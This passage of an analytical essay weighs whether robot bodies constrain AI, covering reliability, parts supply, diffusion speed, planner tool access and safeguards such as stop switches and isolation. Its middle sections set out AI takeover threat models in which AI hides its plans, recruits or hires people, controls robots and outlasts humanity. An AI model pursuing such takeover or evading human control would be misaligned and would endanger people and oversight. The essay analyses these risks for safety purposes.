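h = 24r / (r + c)

hours a day. With five hours of running and one of charging, that is 20 hours. Even if charging took five hours, the robot could work for 12, which is longer than most people's shifts. A short battery life is a greater nuisance far from a socket, such as on a building site or in a forest. Software can stretch a charge a little with more economical movements, and moving the computing to a server can stretch it further.

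Breakdowns are harder to avoid. SOTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed* explains that a robot has hundreds of moving parts and stops when any one of them fails. If each of n parts runs for an average of M hours between failures, the robot fails about every M/n hours. A robot with 200 parts that each average 20,000 hours between failures would fail about every 100 hours.

That is close to what happened in the 96-robot run, which had nine hardware faults in about 660 robot-hours, or one every 73 hours. Faults of all kinds led to an average of only 17 minutes of lost time each, but engineers were in the same hall. A household robot might wait two working days for a technician. If it would otherwise work eight hours a day, it would lose 16 hours of work for every 73 it completed, and be available only 82% of the time.

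At the same fault rate, 10 million robots working eight hours a day would have about 1.1 million hardware faults daily. If each technician could repair ten robots a day, the fleet would need 110,000 technicians. Robots built for long service should break down less often than research models, and software can help by detecting a worn joint early or preventing falls, but a cracked gear would still need replacing. AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September, told Global Times in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" from building a working prototype.

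Robots also wear out for good. If they last five years, an operator with 10 million of them has to buy 2 million a year to keep the same number.

### Parts and factories

Denain and Rivière asked which parts would run out first if money were no object. For each part i, they divided the world's yearly output Sᵢ by the number nᵢ that one humanoid needs. The scarcest part then sets the most humanoids that anyone could build in a year:

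N_max = min(Sᵢ / nᵢ)

Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful. Ten million humanoids with batteries like Figure's would use about 1% of a year's battery production. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. In one estimate, each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and factories make about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit.

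| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These limits assume that no other industry gets any of the parts, so the practical limits are lower. But they are still about ten times the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint Research expects for 2026, so reducers are not holding production back now. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030 under current plans. Reducers need precise machining but no clean rooms, which makes them easier to scale up than computer chips.

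Software affects this limit indirectly, through nᵢ. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in a robot, and few suppliers make the tiny ones that fingers require. If a good policy lets a robot do the job with a simple gripper, the same supply of parts is enough to build more robots.

The supply of rare-earth magnets is a more political limit. Compact, powerful motors generally use them, and China makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths and magnets, and Elon Musk said this had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. AI might eventually help design a good motor without such magnets, but better control software can't replace magnets held up for lack of an export licence.

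Robots also need factories to assemble them. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is no obstacle, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The car industry is already much bigger than that.

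### Permission to operate

Governments can ban robots that work, and unlike a shortage of gears, a ban can reduce the number of usable robots to zero overnight. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways in a day, and Beijing's pause on permits held up companies whose cars had not failed.

Better software can help a company get permission to operate robots, but usually only after the software has built a safety record, which takes time on real roads or in real buildings. In a private factory, the owner decides much of what robots are allowed to do and can fence them off. That may be one reason industrial robots spread decades before robotaxis.

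### Could robots build the robots?

All these limits look weaker if robots can make gears, build factories and repair other robots. Binder argues that AI could then set off an "industrial explosion", in which machines produce more machines at a compounding rate. Binder assumes AGI that can do any remote job at a competitive cost. Such a system would already understand space, physical objects and real-time control, so Binder expects it could operate machinery too.

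Robots would also be cheap compared with wages. If a $30,000 robot does the work of one person who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock.

Binder then calculates how fast an economy of such machines could grow. In an economy with only one product, the answer would be

g = s / k

where g is the yearly growth rate, s is the share of output that goes into extra machines and buildings, and k is how many years of output it takes to build the equipment that produces it. For illustration, let k be 1.4 years. If all output became new equipment, production would double about once a year. If only a tenth did, doubling would take almost ten years. Today s is small because people consume most of what the economy makes, and extra factories would have no workers. If robots could staff them, it would pay to build many more.

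To account for how products in a real economy depend on each other, Binder applies John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest possible growth to US government tables from 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder finds that with full automation, output would double roughly every year. Doubling would take well under two years even with construction delays, and 20 months if half of the output went to people instead of new machines. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of the total.

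Growth would be slower at the start. In Binder's simpler model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The whole economy takes several years to double, while robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

The tables are good evidence of how much steel and electricity a factory needs, but Binder assumes that robots will be able to do the work, and the tables can't establish that. Inference Magazine's doubts about hands and touch apply directly to this assumption. A reader replied in a comment below the magazine's article that truly powerful AI should at least be able to operate any robot as well as a person can by remote control. The phone-packing results support this for one job, but people have tried relatively few of an economy's thousands of jobs through robots.

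Binder also allows for tasks that robots can't do. If people must do a share q of the work, and everyone moves to that work, production can grow by a factor of 1/q before labor runs short, or twentyfold if q is one-twentieth. But the formula assumes that any worker, such as a former cashier, can do the remaining tasks. If one of those tasks is inspecting aircraft engines, training enough inspectors may take years.

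### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any technology spreads so quickly. In a 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a more capable model affects society only after a long chain of events. First someone has to turn the model into a useful product, then people have to learn to use it, and finally organisations and laws have to change. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later stages.

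Their example of an institution that resists change is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. They think many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. This resembles the claim that a body constrains an AI, except that here the constraint is institutions.

Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder also argues that a ban on the robots everywhere would be very hard to maintain, because any state or country that allowed them could grow rich. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects on different grounds, arguing that although AI's effects may be gradual at first, AI won't necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies.

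Robots so far provide evidence for both views. By Counterpoint Research's count, humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier. But the robots have spread mostly where their mistakes do little harm. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that third-quarter growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public transport, and that factory and warehouse use was still mostly experimental. A theme park loses very little when a robot that greets visitors falls over, while a factory that depends on a robot could lose a day's production if it fails.

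A delay of a few years also matters more than Binder suggests, because it gives regulators, unions and safety researchers time to see how robots fail while few robots are in use.

### From 50,000 robots to 10 million

How long would it take to go from roughly today's 50,000 humanoids to 10 million? That is an increase of 200 times, and

log₂(200) ≈ 7.6

so it takes about 7.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, the answer is 7.6 years. At one every three months, it is 1.9 years. The table compares these rates with some that robots and other products have reached. When growth is steady, yearly production and the total in use double at the same rate.

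| Time to double | Where the rate comes from | Time to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | The fast case | 1.9 years |
| 5.4 months | US synthetic rubber production in the Second World War | 3.4 years |
| 6 months | Humanoid production, 2022–2025 | 3.8 years |
| 1 year | The slower case | 7.6 years |
| 22 months | Waymo's cars, from the sizes of its recalls in late 2025 and late 2026 | 14 years |
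| About 7 years | Industrial robots in use | Over 50 years |

The yearly rate has decent support. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, growing nearly 95% a year, and Binder's calculation for an automated economy gives a similar rate. Humanoid forecasts have also tended to be too low. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to reach about 28,000 that year. If Chinese makers had 95% of the market, they shipped about 36,000 in the first nine months.

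Denain and Rivière trust the six-month rate less, because it started from a tiny number of robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that ordinary people direct the expansion and that robots don't yet help much with it.

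Doubling every three months means growing sixteenfold in a year. None of Denain and Rivière's wartime cases grew nearly that fast. The fastest, synthetic rubber, grew 4.65-fold a year, and the government paid for the factories.

The supply of parts shows why the fast case is so demanding. If the number of robots S doubles every T years, and none wear out, factories have to build

P = S × ln 2 / T

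robots a year. With 50,000 robots and a doubling time of three months, that is already about 139,000 a year, more than twice the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Production would pass the 500,000 that today's reducers allow in less than six months, before a new Chinese factory could open. With yearly doubling, it would take almost four years to reach that limit, and reducer makers expect to have expanded by then.

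Builders would also have to plan for much more growth. If a factory takes nine months to build and production doubles every three months, they have to start building capacity for eight times today's production. If production doubles yearly, they need capacity for only 1.7 times. In a Western country where a factory takes two years to build, doubling every three months would require capacity for 256 times today's production.

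Evidence for the fast rate would therefore appear in factories before it appeared in robot numbers. Building times would have to fall from months to weeks, reducer orders would have to grow several times over, and robots would have to do much of the construction and machining. A video of a robot folding clothes well would not be evidence of these changes. For the yearly rate, it would be enough for factories and warehouses to reorder humanoids after trials and for repairs per robot to fall.

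### Why a small fleet can matter

The number of robots limits how much physical work an AI can do, but it is a poor measure of how much the AI can affect the world. Most of the 33 million wheeled robots made in 2025 clean floors. A far smaller number of robots can do much more harm or good if other things depend on them.

Suppose that everything leaving a warehouse goes through several stages. Its output is then the capacity of the slowest stage:

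output = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

If a warehouse has 200 people who can pick 2,000 parcels an hour and two robot arms that can sort 1,000, it ships 1,000 an hour. It still ships 1,000 if two of the people go home. If both arms stop, it ships none until someone repairs them or sorts by hand. How much the arms matter therefore depends on how long it takes to replace them, not on how many other robots there are in the world.

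San Francisco's streets worked in a similar way during the power cut. Waymo's cars were a tiny share of the city's traffic, but a few stopped cars can block a junction that thousands of others need.

A robot can also matter because of where it is allowed to go. Companies use robot dogs for inspection, security and surveillance, so a single one may regularly walk past equipment that few employees ever see. The cheapest models on the market cost around $1,600, so buying ten is easy. Unitree, whose robots had the security weaknesses described earlier, makes about 40% of the world's robot dogs.

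The part of premise 5 about action therefore holds for large amounts of physical work, which need many working machines. It gives much less protection at a sorting line, road junction or power station, where a few existing robots may be enough.

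## Do robot bodies add to an AI's reach or reduce it?

Broken gears, slow motors and a shortage of robots limit what an AI can do through robots. They limit the AI as a whole only if an AI with a body has no other way to act (premise 6). But many robots now run two models, and the premise fits one much better than the other.

### The model that moves and the model that plans

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a system with an orchestrator and an action model. In its example, a person asks a robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the orchestrator looks up the travel itinerary and a weather forecast, and selects the clothes to take. It then sends the action model instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks each instruction into movements that last a few seconds, such as taking the jacket out of the wardrobe, and turns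 these into commands for the joints.

The action model's output goes to the motors, and no number in an action chunk means "send an email", so the model could affect a computer only by pressing the keys with a gripper. This limit comes from the software that receives the output, not from a lack of training on text. The vision-language model it was built from has usually been trained on plenty of text, and Google DeepMind's action model can even write out its reasoning in words before it moves, but nothing except the model itself acts on those words.

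A better action model is confined in the same way. Google DeepMind released its newest action model on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) credits it with improved dexterity, reliability and safety, and InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer* (2026) adds that it should learn faster. These gains in capability don't give the model anywhere new to send its output.

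Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, outputs only text, so it can't move a motor by itself. Instead, it acts through function calling. A developer gives the model a list of functions and the information each one needs. To use a function, the model writes a request with its name and that information, and the developer's program runs it and returns the result. Connecting a robot arm adds to the functions the planner can call.

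Hansen and Xu demonstrate this with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The planner calls Spot's functions for walking and moving its arm, and the robot fetches a packet of popcorn. They also tested the planner with a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in a simulator, and a person who took the action model's place by steering a robot by remote control.

### What the planner can call

Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists the built-in tools for two versions of the model. The streaming version is for robots that need quick answers to live video and sound.

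| Tool | Standard version | Streaming version |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that the developer defines | Yes | Yes |
| Google Search | Yes | Yes |
| Google Maps | Yes | No |
| Reading a web page from its address | Yes | No |
| Running code | Yes | No |
| Operating a computer | Yes | No |

The last tool lets a model look at a computer's screen and choose where to click and what to type. The model can then do much of what a person could do at that computer, including in any open account, so this one tool may add more reach than a hundred narrow functions.

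Both versions could direct the same robot, so the difference in their tools doesn't come from the robot's body. A developer could also narrow this difference by writing a function that runs code and adding it to the streaming version. The table shows only what Google makes available, and nobody seems to have published how many working robots have a planner with these tools switched on.

An AI's reach depends on its permissions as well as its connections. A planner connected to a calendar may have permission to read it but not to change it. The program that runs the functions is a good place to enforce such rules, because it can reject a request whatever the model writes. An instruction in the model's prompt is less reliable, because the model may misinterpret it or fail to follow it.

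### Reach without a body

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents with no body. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that they can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user lets them access. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month subscribers to its $20-a-month subscribers, and to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

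Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that every Dot runs a browser on a separate cloud computer and that users can link it to over 4,000 apps. It can keep working after the user has left, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions. At launch the Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, which also steered simulated robot arms in the OmniAct tests, so the same general model has worked through both robot arms and email accounts.

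A little set notation makes the point about premise 6 clearer. If Aᵢ is the set of things that an AI can affect through connection i, then its reach is at least

A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

An AI's reach includes everything that each of its connections lets it do, so connecting a robot can add to that reach but can't reduce it. Some jobs also need two connections together. An AI that can order a gear online and also control an arm might repair a machine, which it couldn't do with only one of the two. Reach falls only if somebody takes other connections away. People might well do that when they put a general model in charge of a heavy machine, but the reduction would result from their decision rather than from the body.

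### Hiring people

Agents without bodies can also pay people to do physical work. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets a software agent search for workers by skill, place and price, post a task, and pay once it is done. The legal paper *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires someone gains all of that person's physical abilities, such as driving, moving objects and dealing with people face to face. Human hands also remain much better than robot hands.

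The site's own figures overstate how far this has progressed. More than 776,000 people had signed up when JURIST published *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), but the tasks were small, such as checking that a shop's address exists or holding up a sign for a photo.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied the 303 tasks publicly visible on a hiring site one day in February. Ninety-nine had come through channels meant for software, and the median pay was $25 per worker. But a person may have been behind any of the 99, and workers could do about 92% of all the tasks remotely. Only 37 tasks were marked as complete, and 35 of those had no record of a worker being hired. Mehta and Deshkumar also found requests for fraud, so the site needs better screening. But their data are weak evidence that AI agents already get much physical work done by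 hiring people.

Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses, is a better example. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Another agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs is their legal employer, so the agents were hiring with a company's money and permission. This seems to support Häon and Stocking's view that persuasion would be easier for today's AI than handling objects, since an agent could recruit a barista well before a robot could fully replace one.

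### The argument from dependence

Some people who worry about AI takeover think robots matter for another reason, which is that they could end AI's need for human labour. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI needs electricity, chips and data centres, which somebody has to maintain and eventually replace.
2. People do much of this work today.
3. An AI that killed everyone, or lost their cooperation, would therefore soon stop running.
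4. Capable enough robots could do the work instead.
5. An AI that controlled those robots would no longer need people, and would lose a reason not to act against them.

If the argument is right, the original claim has things backwards, because keeping AI out of robots would be the real constraint.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, debates the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* She defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems that could keep growing in number if every human died. They would have to run the power plants, mine the quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the chips. Cotra thinks an AI would have to be self-sufficient to wipe out humanity.

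Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND identifies a similar requirement, though he started from a more sceptical position. Vermeer's team set out to show that AI could not conclusively threaten humanity with extinction, and concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, control key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without human support. Robots could help an AI control physical systems and would probably be essential for carrying on without people.

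Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might overtake its makers. According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview, he describes how superintelligent systems in a data centre might steer robots like today's best as they weld, screw and build. Before that, the AI systems might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Kokotajlo expects this to lead by default to AI takeover and human extinction, because such an AI could pursue its goals better without people.

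### Does needing people restrain an AI?

Nobody seriously disputes the first two steps. The third is also plausible, but limited. The forecasting project AI Impacts argues that if everyone on Earth died today, the AI responsible would probably doom itself too. But that deters only an AI that plans ahead and wants to keep running, and a reckless one could do enormous harm before the power failed.

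An AI's dependence on people also does more to prevent extinction than to prevent a loss of control, since rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. In a reply to Vermeer, the Existential Risk Observatory points out that an AI that had already taken control could wait as long as it needed to carry out its plans. It could have people build the robots during that time.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could defeat humanity without starting with bodies. They could earn money, recruit human allies and operate machines remotely. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet, and thinks we should worry about such people even if they could reach Earth only through the internet. He bases the population's size on an estimate that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred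 million copies of it for a year.

Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that these copies can do any job a person could do from a computer and that they cooperate against us. If they didn't cooperate, people might still use some of them to stop the others. Karnofsky also accepts that people's ability to unplug servers would hinder the AIs, but expects a large population of AIs to find a way around it. That expectation is the most speculative part of the case. Even so, hiring and persuasion already work to some degree, so the third step offers less protection than it first seems.

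### How many people would it still need?

Robots could weaken this protection without replacing everyone. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and would like somebody to map their work and track the number over time. Cotra argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of people who had been coerced or had changed sides could be enough to keep AI systems running.

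As a rough illustration, if H₀ people do the work today and robots take over a share a of it, the number still needed is

H = H₀ × (1 − a)

With H₀ at 30 million, the results are as follows.

| Share of the work that robots do | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1,500,000 |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Lee expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people doing the rest, because a simple machine bolted to the floor is cheaper than a humanoid if somebody brings it the parts. On these figures, the remaining work would take between 300,000 and 1.5 million people, who could cause a great deal of trouble by refusing to do it. The real number would probably be higher, because a mine in Chile that needs a person for only an hour a month still needs that person to be in Chile. The amount of work would also grow if the AI population did.

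Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree partly over why humanoid robots aren't more useful yet. Cotra mainly blames their software, which could improve quickly, while Lee points to problems with hands, batteries and repairs.

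Lee's favourite example is Starship, whose delivery robots were bringing lunch to people at George Mason University six years before the debate. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but suspects the reasons are reliability, maintenance and thin profits.

Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a clever enough system could work out the rest by trial and error. Binder's growth calculation supports Cotra on the speed of expansion, but not on whether robots will be able to do the work.

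Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest that the slow forecast is wrong. Shipments have risen rapidly since 2025, but most of the robots went to shows, research and data collection. The rise somewhat supports Cotra's view, but it is weak evidence about whether robots could repair a power plant.

### Whose robots would they be?

The fifth step depends on the AI controlling the robots. A power company could own ten thousand excellent repair robots and still decide what they do, who can update them and which model runs them. An AI elsewhere would gain nothing from those robots unless it could command them, so capable robots don't by themselves remove the constraint.

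Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile actor with AI. They worry most about general AI combined with robots that move freely, have skilful hands and carry plenty of computing power. Most of today's robots lack at least one of those features. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has no hands. The attacks they describe are hypothetical, and they judge that the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most settings.

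Owners may voluntarily give AI control of their robots. Karnofsky expects companies to put AI in charge of large numbers of robots because it makes money, and planners that coordinate several robots are already on sale. This seems more likely than an AI secretly hacking a million machines, and it would be easier to see coming. It would happen through ordinary decisions about which model runs a warehouse and which commands need a person's approval.

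### A robot with no other connection

There is still a good case for the original claim. Suppose OmniAct runs on a computer beside an OpenYAM arm, with no network. The arm can reach 76 centimetres, so even if it could turn all the way round, it could touch only about 1.8 square metres of table. OmniAct would clearly have less reach than a Dot, which can write to people on every continent. The example is realistic, since many factory robots are nearly as isolated.

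But this comparison changes two things at once, the body and the network. It helps to separate them.

| | No network | Email, web and payments |
|---|---|---|
| **No robot** | Only the people who read its output | Online systems, and people it can contact or hire |
| **With a robot** | The above, plus whatever the robot can touch | All of these, including jobs that need both |

In either column, adding the robot increases reach. The isolated arm has less reach than the Dot because the arm lacks a network. Without the arm too, OmniAct would produce joint movements with nothing to carry them out.

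Isolation also works less well for a general model than for a motor policy. A planner with a speaker can talk to anyone in the room, and that person might use a phone on its behalf. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep robots connected, because the robot that packs for London is more useful if it can check the weather.

Premise 6 is therefore true of a motor policy that drives only joints, but false of a general planner unless people withhold its other connections. The evidence for this is strong, because developers document what their planners can call, and agents without bodies are already on the market. It is much less clear how widely operators allow these connections on working robots. Whether robots will end AI's need for people is even less certain, because the answer depends on forecasts that differ by decades and on a head count that nobody has made.

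## What would make a robot body a real limit?

A robot's body limits the AI inside it only if people design and run the robot so that the six premises hold. Seven conditions would largely achieve this, but each would somewhat reduce the robot's performance, make it harder to repair or make it less safe.

| Condition | Reach it removes | Reach it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and inference on board | Control of the robot by a larger model elsewhere | Any network or tools the on-board model can use | A smaller model and more drain on the battery |
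| No outside network | Online systems, distant people and other sites | People and machines nearby | Nobody can diagnose, repair or stop the robot from a distance |
| No experience sent back | Any effect of its recordings on other robots | Everything the robot itself does | Its mistakes don't help to improve the shared model |
| Updates only by hand, after testing | Sudden changes to many robots, and attacks through a remote update channel | A bad update that passes the tests | Known defects last longer |
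| No other tools or accounts | Email, payments, doors and lifts | Whatever the robot can touch, including a keyboard | The robot can't look up an order or call a lift |
| Mechanical limits on force and speed | Heavy or fast actions | Light actions with serious effects, such as pressing a button | Slower work and smaller loads |
| A stop switch that doesn't depend on the model | Anything the robot would do after someone presses it | Anything it does before that | Unnecessary stops, and someone has to be close enough to press it |

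The conditions overlap, but each is still needed. A robot without an outside network connection can't upload its recordings, but a technician could still carry them out on a drive. The robot can't send an email either, but it might have a local connection to the building's doors.

These conditions also confine only one copy of a model. To confine the model as a whole, its developer would have to apply them to every copy and prevent other people from getting the original file.

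### What an on-board model gives up

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* compares Google DeepMind's larger model with its on-device model from earlier in 2025. The larger model did better on all three robots, whether the change was to the scene, the wording of the instruction, the movement required or the whole task. But the on-device model was older, had less training data and needed separate weights for each robot, so its size explains only part of the gap.

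Google DeepMind's documentation for its newer small model, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), describes the model as competitive with larger ones on tasks like those it trained on, but weaker at unfamiliar tasks and at controlling robots with many joints. The company doesn't quantify either gap, but it does compare the model with the older on-device one on a Dexmate robot that was new to both. As the amount of training data per task increased, the new model's success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6%, while the old one's rose from 13.3% to 33.3%.

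How much performance a robot loses by running inference on board depends on how much its job varies. A warehouse arm that moves the same kinds of box every day may lose very little, while a household robot that gets a new request every hour would lose more.

Developers can also shrink a large model. On 4 December 2026, Multiverse Computing released Ash, a compressed version of π0.5. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026) reports that two versions of Ash, each about 60% smaller than π0.5, ran on an on-board computer where the original ran out of memory. らぼまる's *Multiverse Computing、Ash公開 エッジPC動作、推論高速化* (2026) quotes the company's claim that Ash needs half the memory and runs in 40–50% less time.

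The most detailed account is Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), a summary that an AI model wrote from the company's post, so its figures need some caution. It identifies the computer as a Jetson Orin Nano Super with 8 gigabytes of memory. π0.5 has 3.62 billion parameters, which would take 7.2 gigabytes at two bytes each and leave little room for anything else. Ash takes about 2.9 gigabytes and makes roughly four decisions a second at about five joules each, or 20 watts.

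On one simulated test, a version of Ash succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the original π0.5. But Ash had also been trained on extra data. A full-size π0.5 with extra training on simulated data scored 29.9%, so the improvement came from the training, and compression made little difference. Multiverse ran all the tests itself, in simulation, and has not yet compared the models on a physical robot.

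Better chips will also make on-board inference faster. Nvidia told The Robot Report that its Jetson Orin Nano 2 runs models twice as fast as the board in Ash's tests, with the same 8 gigabytes of memory.

Small models make it easier to isolate a robot, but they are also easier to copy, and anyone can download Ash's weights.

### Limits that work whatever the model does

A limit on force or speed is most useful when the hardware or a separate controller enforces it, because it then holds even if the policy asks for something dangerous. Suppose part of an arm with mass m hits a person at speed v, and the person's body gives way like a spring of stiffness k. If all the energy of the movement goes into the spring, the peak force is

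F = v √(mk)

If the mass is 10 kilograms and the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, the arm has to stay below 0.5 metres per second to keep the force under 250 newtons. An arm that could otherwise move at two metres per second might take four times as long to make each movement at that speed. A real assessment would also consider sharp edges and motors that keep pushing after contact. No force limit would prevent the harm in one of Alt and colleagues' examples, in which a robot gently hands a knife to a toddler.

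The stop switch needs the same independence. According to Parada, Google DeepMind's planner can detect that someone is too close and call a function that stops the robot. This safeguard is useful, but it fails if the planner doesn't detect the person or doesn't call the function. A button that cuts power to the motors through its own circuit doesn't depend on the planner. If the robot would fall over without power, the circuit can start a simple controller that lowers it to the ground before the power is cut.

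A robot can also stop by default. In this design, a transmitter sends a short "keep running" signal several times a second, and a circuit on the robot brakes if no signal arrives for t seconds. If the robot is moving at speed v and brakes with deceleration a, it travels at most

d = vt + v² / (2a)

after the last signal. With half a second of waiting and a deceleration of two metres per second squared, that is 0.75 metres for a robot moving at one metre per second, and two metres for one moving twice as fast. The transmitter can be a short-range radio that carries nothing else, so it doesn't break the rule against an outside network.

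Alt and colleagues worry that a robot with capable hands might remove its own safety hardware. They don't report a case of this, but a second stop control that the robot can't reach is a cheap precaution.

### Why isolation can be unsafe

An isolated robot keeps every defect it had when someone last updated it. Suppose a company has 1,000 isolated robots, five at each of 200 sites, and finds a fault that causes one accident per 1,000 robot-days. Ten technicians who can each visit two sites a day need ten days to install the correction. The robots still waiting would run for a total of 5,500 robot-days and have five or six accidents on average. If the company could update all the robots within a day, it would expect at most one accident.

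The company can avoid most of these accidents by phoning the sites and asking staff to switch the robots off until a technician comes. Each site then loses up to ten days of work. This only works if the company knows where its robots are and somebody answers the phone, which is more likely for warehouses than for private homes.

One advantage of slow updates is that if the new version turns out to be faulty, only 100 robots have it after the first day. But updating robots by hand doesn't keep out every attack, since a technician's drive can carry malicious software. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, could spread through USB sticks to computers that had no internet connection.

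Isolation also hides problems from the robot's maker, who could fix them. If no data leaves the robot, the maker learns about a near miss only if someone at the site reports it. A log that technicians read during their visits would help, and the maker could use it to find faults without training a model on it.

### Safer ways to stay connected

Most operators will want their robots connected, so partial measures matter more than complete isolation. The most familiar is staged release, in which some robots get an update before the rest. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 robot-days, an operator needs about 3,000 robot-days of use. That takes a month with a first stage of 100 robots, or six days with 500. Either way, the operator should expect about three failures. But if something triggers the fault in every updated robot at once, the larger stage puts five times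 as many out of action.

An operator can also run different models in different groups of robots. Suppose each model has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of a failure that stops every robot using it. If the whole fleet uses one model, it all stops about once every 1,000 days. If each half uses a different model and the models fail independently, half the fleet stops about once every 500 days, but the whole fleet stops only about once every million days.

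Independence is hard to achieve, however. A fleet split between π0.5 and Ash would not have two independent models, because one is a compressed form of the other. Even unrelated models can fail together if they depend on the same servers or the same remote staff. The operator also has to test and correct both models, which is expensive for a small company.

A local safety controller can protect people even when a remote policy is wrong. Google DeepMind advises developers to combine its on-device model with other safety layers, including a reasoning model that checks whether a task is safe, controllers that prevent collisions and limit force, and safety hardware suited to the robot.

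*CLIFT* (2026), which adapts the on-device model to humanoids, shows why at least one layer has to be fast. The model sets target positions for the arms and hands, a walking speed and a direction, and a separate controller turns these into joint movements and keeps the robot balanced. The model plans 1.6 seconds ahead and makes a new plan only when the robot has finished the old one. Someone could step in front of the robot just after a plan begins, so a faster system has to detect people. The balance controller can't do this because its task is to carry out the model's commands.

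Operators can also limit what a server may command. For example, a warehouse robot could accept only destinations inside its own aisles and speeds of up to one metre per second. An attacker who took over the server could then send boxes to the wrong place but couldn't drive the robot into the street. This protection works only if the server can't change the limits. If it can update the program that enforces them, whoever controls the server can remove them.

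### What the rules require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes several of these measures compulsory. It starts to apply on 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006 on the same day, as the Northern Ireland Assembly notes. Machinery that reaches the EU market before then has to comply with the old directive, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The new requirements include these:

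- With a few exceptions, a machine must have an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode. It may only back up other safeguards, not replace them.
- Losing the power supply or network connection must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from stopping.
- A machine whose behaviour can change through learning must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
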